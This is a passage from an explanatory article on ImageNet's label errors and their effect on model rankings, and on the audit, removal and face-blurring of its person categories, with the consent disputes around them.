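| Total | 50,000 | 43,964 | 6,036 |

The 6,036 wrong labels are 12.1% of the total. Some are plain mistakes, such as a suspension bridge labelled "pier". Others take expert knowledge to spot. The annotators identified one "Saharan horned viper" as a sidewinder, a similar-looking American snake, after tracing the photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah. A third of the images are multi-label, about twice the share that Anzaku and colleagues used for the validation set. This is further reason to doubt that multi-label images are three times as common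 in ImageNetV2 as in the validation set.

The 12% figure is uncertain. Guo compared ReImageNet with the labels from Beyer and colleagues and found that, for 86% of images, the two sets agree on whether the original label is right. After leaving out images on which the annotators were unsure, Guo puts the error rate at 11.1% by ReImageNet and 15.7% by the Beyer labels. The original label is wrong according to both sets for only 3,008 images, or about 6%.

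### What the new labels do to scores

Volkov and colleagues rescored ten models on the 48,114 images that contain at least one of the 1,000 categories. An answer counts as correct under the new labels if it matches any valid category. Five of the results are:

| Model | Type | Original labels | New labels | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-02 | Trained on ImageNet labels | 91.33% | 91.38% | +0.05 |
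| EfficientNet-L2 | Trained on ImageNet labels | 89.82% | 90.52% | +0.70 |
| SigLIP2-g | Trained to match images with text | 86.74% | 88.99% | +2.25 |
| GPT-5.4 | Multimodal language model | 72.54% | 77.64% | +5.10 |
| Qwen3-VL | Multimodal language model | 70.95% | 77.04% | +6.09 |

The more closely a model's training followed ImageNet's labels, the less the model gained. This is probably because such models learn the labelling habits along with the objects, so repeating the mistakes raises their original scores. The published figures allow a rough check. EVA-02 gave a valid answer on about 42,570 of the images whose original label is right, but it matched the original label on about 43,940 images overall. It must therefore have repeated the original label on at least 1,370 of the 4,150 images where ReImageNet marks that label as wrong and gives another category. In some of these cases,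 the annotators may be mistaken rather than EVA-02.

Scoring with the original labels thus overstates the lead of models trained on ImageNet. With the corrected labels, EVA-02's lead over GPT-5.4 shrinks from 18.8 points to 13.7. On the 2,763 single-category images whose original label was wrong, GPT-5.4 scores 46.1% and EVA-02 35.6%. But part of this shift could be an artefact, because the second pass used suggestions from multimodal language models, which may have biased annotators towards the answers such models tend to give.

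Volkov and colleagues acknowledge that suggestions may have influenced the annotators, who all have a European background and include no experts on the many animal species. They also note that a mistake in a category's definition affects every image in that category, and that photographs from 2012 may no longer represent how some objects look. Another limit they name is that the project covers only the validation set, so it gives no error rate for the training images.

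### How 99.7% and 12% can both be right

The organisers found 5 errors when they checked 1,500 test images, which is where the 99.7% figure comes from. At an error rate of 12%, they should have found about 180. Chance cannot explain the difference, and differences between the test and validation images are unlikely to explain it either, because both sets came from the same random split.

In the precision check, people judged only whether the named object was present, whereas ReImageNet's annotators started from the photograph and decided which of the 1,000 categories it showed. Someone who sees the sidewinder labeled "horned viper" will probably accept the label, because the snake is a desert viper with horns. They will notice the error only if they also consider the sidewinder category.

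The two projects also defined their categories differently. ReImageNet based its definitions on what the photographs show, and its annotators ignored objects that do not stand out. An original label that names a small object in the background can therefore pass the precision check but be wrong according to ReImageNet's labels.

### Errors in later test sets

The many other test sets built from ImageNet's images or categories have similar problems. Volkov and colleagues used the answers of GPT-5.4 and SigLIP2-g to estimate the minimum number of wrong labels in six of them. When the two models agree on an ImageNet validation image, their answer is wrong 4.74% of the time, judged by ReImageNet's labels. They agree on 6,801 photographs in ImageNetV2, and their answer conflicts with the recorded label for 11.15% of these. If the models are equally reliable on both sets, wrong labels must account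 for the extra 6.41 percentage points, or at least 436 photographs.

The true number is probably higher. Guo finds that 11.9% of ImageNetV2's labels are wrong when judged against Anzaku's labels, despite the review by Recht and colleagues. The comparable figure for the validation set is 15.7%, based on a similar procedure by Beyer and colleagues. Wrong labels are therefore unlikely to explain why programs score lower on ImageNetV2.

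The problem is worse in test sets that researchers make difficult on purpose by keeping only images that programs get wrong. A program fails when the photograph is hard, but it also fails when the label is wrong. Guo's audit, published in November 2026, measures the effect with a simple relation:

θ = π × c / f

Guo kept only the validation images that 66 programs all got wrong. Under 4% of all images passed this filter, but about 21% of the wrongly labelled ones did, so the share of wrong labels rose from 11.1% among all the images to 61% among those kept.

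ImageNet-Hard, a set of 10,980 images, came from a filter of this kind. Its makers kept images that CLIP, a program that matches pictures with text, misclassified in all 324 crops they tried. About half of the images come from ImageNet, and according to ReImageNet's labels, 32% of those have no correct answer on record. For the other half, Guo relied on one volunteer, who judged a sample of 200 without seeing any program's answers and found that 41% of the 143 that could be decided were mislabelled. Together, the two figures give an estimate of 36% for the whole set, or 44% after correcting for errors the volunteer probably missed. The makers had estimated 14.7%.

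Filtering does not always have this result. ImageNet-A also consists of images that programs got wrong, but people then selected the clear photographs of single objects. The same volunteer found 10% of its labels wrong, about the same share as in ImageNet.

Even in ImageNet-Hard, corrected labels change the ranking of programs only slightly. Guo rescored 103 programs on the ImageNet-Hard images that came from ImageNet, counting an answer as correct only if ReImageNet's annotators had found that category in the image. The best program's accuracy rose from 64.3% to 65.3%, and no program in the top ten moved by more than two places.

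## Auditing the categories of people

ImageNet-1k has only three categories of people: scuba diver, bridegroom and baseball player. The full database had 2,832, which contained about 1.18 million photographs, or 8.3% of the total. Some of these categories were slurs, and many others, such as "debtor", named traits that a photograph cannot show. The ImageNet team began to audit them in 2018 and withdrew most of them in 2021.

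### How the labels got in

*Towards Fairer Datasets* (Yang, Qinami and colleagues, 2019) traces the problem to several steps of the original procedure. Two of its five authors, Li and Deng, had created ImageNet.

The slurs came from WordNet, whose vocabulary dates from the last century. In 2009 the team dropped every synset whose definition carried a warning such as "offensive", "derogatory" or "slur". But this filter missed offensive synsets that had no such warning, and others that had an inoffensive definition but an offensive synonym.

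Even when a category named a trait that nobody can see, a few images usually passed the workers' vote. The voting rule was stricter for difficult categories, but there were thousands of candidate images, and workers tend to say yes when asked whether a picture shows a given thing. Search engines made this worse by returning the most distinctive pictures for each word. In a notice on the ImageNet website, Yang and colleagues give the example of "Bahamian", a category made up mostly of people in traditional costume, which Bahamians wear only on special occasions. Workers agreed on these pictures because they fitted a stereotype, so their agreement doesn't show that nationality is visible.

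### Sorting the words

In the first step of the audit, twelve graduate students from four countries read the name and definition of each category and marked it as offensive, sensitive or safe. "Offensive" covered slurs and profanity, while "sensitive" covered words that could offend if misapplied, such as "orphan", "separatist" and "Zen Buddhist". When in doubt, the students were to mark a category as offensive or sensitive rather than safe.

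The ImageNet team marked 1,593 categories of people as unsafe. According to The Art Newspaper (2019), 438 of these were offensive and 1,155 were sensitive. Most were therefore unsafe because of how someone might use the word, not because the word itself was an insult.

The students were not entirely consistent. Their instructions listed "woman" as sensitive because it classifies people by sex, but they marked "daughter" and "sister" as safe. They judged the words without looking at the photographs. Yang and colleagues warn that even when a label is "safe", inferring it from someone's appearance may not be possible, useful or ethical.

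### Rating imageability

Mechanical Turk workers then rated the remaining 1,239 categories for imageability, a psychological measure of how easily a word calls up a mental picture. The scale ran from 1 (very hard) to 5 (very easy). The team discarded the ratings of workers who did badly on control questions, and collected more ratings for a category until three new ones in a row fell close to the earlier average. This took 8.8 ratings per category on average.

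The median score was 2.60. The team recommended using only categories that scored 4 or more, which left 158:

| Result | Categories | Images |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 1,593 | 600,040 |
| Safe, imageability below 4 | 1,081 | 443,547 |
| Safe, imageability 4 or more | 158 | 133,697 |
| Total | 2,832 | 1,177,284 |

The rating was meant to identify words such as "philanthropist", which describes what people do with their money rather than how they look. It worked well on such abstract words. "Hobbyist" scored 1.20 and "job candidate" 2.64, while "skier" scored 4.50.

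But a category can be easy to picture without being recognisable in a photograph. "Daughter" scored the maximum of 5.0, perhaps because many workers could picture their own, but a daughter looks no different from any other girl or woman. "Beekeeper" scored 4.6, and its photographs mostly show people with bees. A program trained on them could learn to rely on the bees and fail to recognise a beekeeper without them. Workers also gave low scores to words they did not know. "Cotter", a peasant in the Scottish Highlands, scored 1.70, compared with 3.36 for "peasant".

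The team also tested whether imageable categories are easier for programs to recognise. It trained a 34-layer ResNet on 143 of the safe categories, and the program's accuracy was 63.8% on those that scored 4 or more for imageability and 53.0% on the rest. The correlation between imageability and accuracy was weak, at 0.23, so imageability accounted for about 5% of the variation. High accuracy does not show that a category describes something visible about people. "Ancient", meaning a person who lived in ancient times, scored 2.5 for imageability, but the program recognised 89% of its images because many of them showed old artefacts.

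### Who is in the photographs

In the third step, workers looked at 100 photographs from each of the 139 safe and imageable categories that had at least that many. They recorded the perceived gender, skin colour and age group of the people who fitted the category. The team accepted an answer when at least two workers agreed on it and they made up at least half of those who had seen the image.

Women were under-represented overall, although some categories consisted mostly of women. On average, only 6.2% of a category's images showed someone with dark skin. Most of the categories with much higher shares, such as "rapper" (66.4%) and "basketball player" (34.5%), followed stereotypes. "First lady" reached 51.9% because most of its photographs were of Michelle Obama.

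Yang and colleagues decided not to release these labels, because a wrong guess about gender, skin colour or age could distress the person in the photograph. They instead proposed a web tool that would balance a category by removing images of over-represented groups. Users might work out the hidden label of a removed image, so the tool would also discard 10% of the images from the smallest group. Without labels for individual images, however, other researchers cannot measure whether programs make more mistakes on some groups than on others. The ImageNet team did not mention the tool when it announced its changes in 2021.

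The contest images also have a geographic imbalance, which removing categories of people does not change. Yang and colleagues cite two earlier studies, by Shreya Shankar and colleagues and by Terrance DeVries and colleagues, which found that most of the images come from Europe and the United States and that programs trained on them have difficulty with images from other places.

### "Excavating AI" and ImageNet Roulette

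The labels became widely known in September 2019, when the media scholar Kate Crawford and the artist Trevor Paglen opened an exhibition of training images in Milan. Their accompanying essay, *Excavating AI*, describes a child in sunglasses labelled "failure" and a woman asleep in an aeroplane seat labelled "snob".

They criticise the assumptions behind the categories as well as the offensive words. They write that anyone who trains a program to recognise "kleptomaniacs" assumes that kleptomaniacs share an essence, that it shows in their appearance and that statistical methods can detect it. They compare this to physiognomy, the discredited practice of reading character from faces. ImageNet even had separate categories for assistant and associate professors, although academic rank isn't visible in a photograph. In their view, deleting slurs or balancing skin tones would not solve the problem,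 because someone still has to decide what each picture means.

To demonstrate the labels, they trained a program only on the categories of people and put it online as ImageNet Roulette. Visitors uploaded a photograph, and the program labeled each face it found. Many of the labels were cruel or absurd. Paglen, in *ImageNet Roulette*, calls the project a provocation. The project is weak evidence about programs in ordinary use, because this one had to put every face into some category of person, while programs trained on ImageNet-1k have only three such categories. The essay wrongly states that the contest set had none. The website is now offline, but the work survives as a gallery installation.

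The essay is dated 19 September 2019, two days after the ImageNet team announced that it would remove the unsafe categories. The audit, however, came before the art project. In the notice, Yang and colleagues date the start of their work to 1 September 2018. They disabled downloads of the full database in January 2019 and submitted their paper in August. Crawford and Paglen also report that the photographs of people began to disappear in January. The exhibition, which opened on 12 September, could still have influenced the timing of the announcement. The two groups were also in contact, since Crawford and Paglen thank Olga Russakovsky, who co-wrote the audit paper, in their essay.

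### Lyons's objection

Michael Lyons, who studies facial expressions, accused Crawford and Paglen of using people's photographs without consent, a practice they had criticised. Their exhibition included more than a hundred images from JAFFE, a set of photographs of ten Japanese women that Lyons and two colleagues made in 1996. Lyons (2020), in *Excavating "Excavating AI"*, explains that the women had agreed only to non-commercial scientific use. After visitors and press photographers took pictures of the exhibits, a photograph that clearly showed one woman's face went on sale at Getty Images. Crawford had said that people who recognised themselves could ask to have their picture removed, but Lyons replies that consent has to come beforehand.

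Lyons also disputes what the essay says about JAFFE, its introductory example of a training set. Crawford and Paglen wrote that JAFFE was meant to help machines recognise emotions. In a second article, *"Excavating AI" Re-excavated* (2021), Lyons answers that it was meant to test a mathematical model of how people perceive facial expressions, and that other researchers later adopted the images for machine learning. The journal *AI & Society*, which had republished the essay, then published Crawford and Paglen's *Correction to: Excavating AI* (2021), which removed the sentence about JAFFE's purpose, as well as a figure that raised copyright and consent concerns.

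Lyons, a creator of JAFFE, declares a personal stake in the dispute. The objection about consent is strong because Lyons holds Crawford and Paglen to the standard they apply to ImageNet. The objection does not affect their findings about ImageNet's labels, which Lyons does not contest.

### Consent and harmful images

In *Large Datasets*, Prabhu and Birhane (2020) examined the contest set, which the team's audit had not covered. Their main complaint is that nobody asked the people in the photographs for permission. They argue that a Creative Commons licence does not solve this, because it covers only copyright, which the photographer usually holds, and not the privacy of the person shown.

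They used face detection programs to count people in the training and validation images, and a program that scores sexual content to decide where to look more closely. They then checked images by hand and confirmed 62, from five clothing categories including "bikini" and "miniskirt", as pornographic, voyeuristic or otherwise taken or shared without consent. The search concentrated on these categories, so 62 should be treated as a minimum. An audit of the category names would not have found such images, because "bikini" is a harmless name for an object.

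Prabhu and Birhane also ran photographs through a commercial face search engine and easily identified some of the people, most of them women, including teachers and medical professionals. This makes blackmail a practical risk. Their proposed remedies include deleting the harmful images, replacing others with photographs of people who have agreed and been paid, and blurring faces. They credit the ImageNet team with serious efforts to correct the database but want ethics boards to review large image collections before release.

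### How many categories remain

On 11 March 2021, ImageNet (2021) announced that it had removed 2,702 categories of people from the full database. The audit had recommended keeping 158 of the 2,832 categories, but removing 2,702 would leave 130, a number that some accounts repeat.

The released files match the audit. Luccioni and Crawford (2024), in *The Nine Lives of ImageNet*, count 19,167 categories in the 2021 version, 2,674 fewer than before, which leaves 158 categories of people. The number of images fell by 1,043,587, exactly the sum of the audit's unsafe and low-imageability images. The announcement's figure of 2,702 therefore appears to be a mistake, though the source of the extra 28 is unclear.

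### Blurring the faces

The same announcement introduced a version of the contest images with blurred faces. In *A Study of Face Obfuscation in ImageNet*, Yang, Yau and colleagues (2021) ran Amazon's face detector on all 1,431,093 images and had Mechanical Turk workers correct the results. They found 562,626 faces in 243,198 images, or 17% of the images. Prabhu and Birhane had counted 83,436 images with people, about 6% of those they examined. Their count was therefore far too low, probably because they relied on automatic detection alone.

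Faces appear in 59% of images in the clothing categories but in fewer than 2% of bird images. To check the labelling, two graduate students inspected 20 categories they expected to be difficult. After the workers' corrections, about one face per 50 images was still unlabelled on average.

The team then trained the same types of network on the original and blurred images, and tested each on the kind of images it was trained on. Blurring lowered top-5 accuracy by 0.1 to 0.7 percentage points, averaging 0.4. Covering the faces completely lowered it by 0.7 points on average. Networks trained on blurred images also did about as well as those trained on the originals when fine-tuned for four other tasks. Accuracy fell more for objects that people hold or wear near the face. *De-Facing ImageNet*, a summary published by DeepLearning.AI, reports drops of nearly 9% for masks and harmonicas.

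Blurring makes face searches harder, but Yang and colleagues acknowledge that it does not guarantee anonymity, since clothing or height can still identify someone. The team told VentureBeat that the blurred version would replace the original (*ImageNet creators find blurring faces for privacy has a minimal impact*). Three years later, Luccioni and Crawford found both versions on the ImageNet website.

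### What the changes left in place

Luccioni and Crawford also found 25,593 images from withdrawn categories that had stayed in the database under another label. One set had moved from "cover girl" to "G-string". Among the 158 remaining categories, "sleeper" includes people photographed asleep on trains and in bed, apparently without knowing it, and "birth" includes a close-up of a woman giving birth. These categories passed because the students and the imageability raters had judged them by name, without looking at photographs.

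Crawford had co-written "Excavating AI", and the 2024 paper similarly concludes that assigning an identity to someone from a photograph is wrong in itself, however carefully the categories are chosen. The argument is convincing for labels such as "stranger" and "friend", which describe a relationship that the picture cannot show, but weaker for "skier", which describes a visible activity. The ImageNet team had come close to this distinction in its own paper when it asked whether "basketball player" should become "person interacting with a basketball".

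The removals also did not change the copies that researchers already had. Luccioni and Crawford examined 65 published models trained on versions of the full database. Most were trained before the 2021 release. Of the 20 trained after it, only one used the new version. The other 19, including seven versions of EVA-02, were trained on copies that still had the old categories of people.

A model fine-tuned for a new task no longer produces the old labels, but its earlier layers still come from training on them. Luccioni and Crawford did not measure how this affects the model. They counted only public models and could not tell how many commercial systems had used the withdrawn categories.
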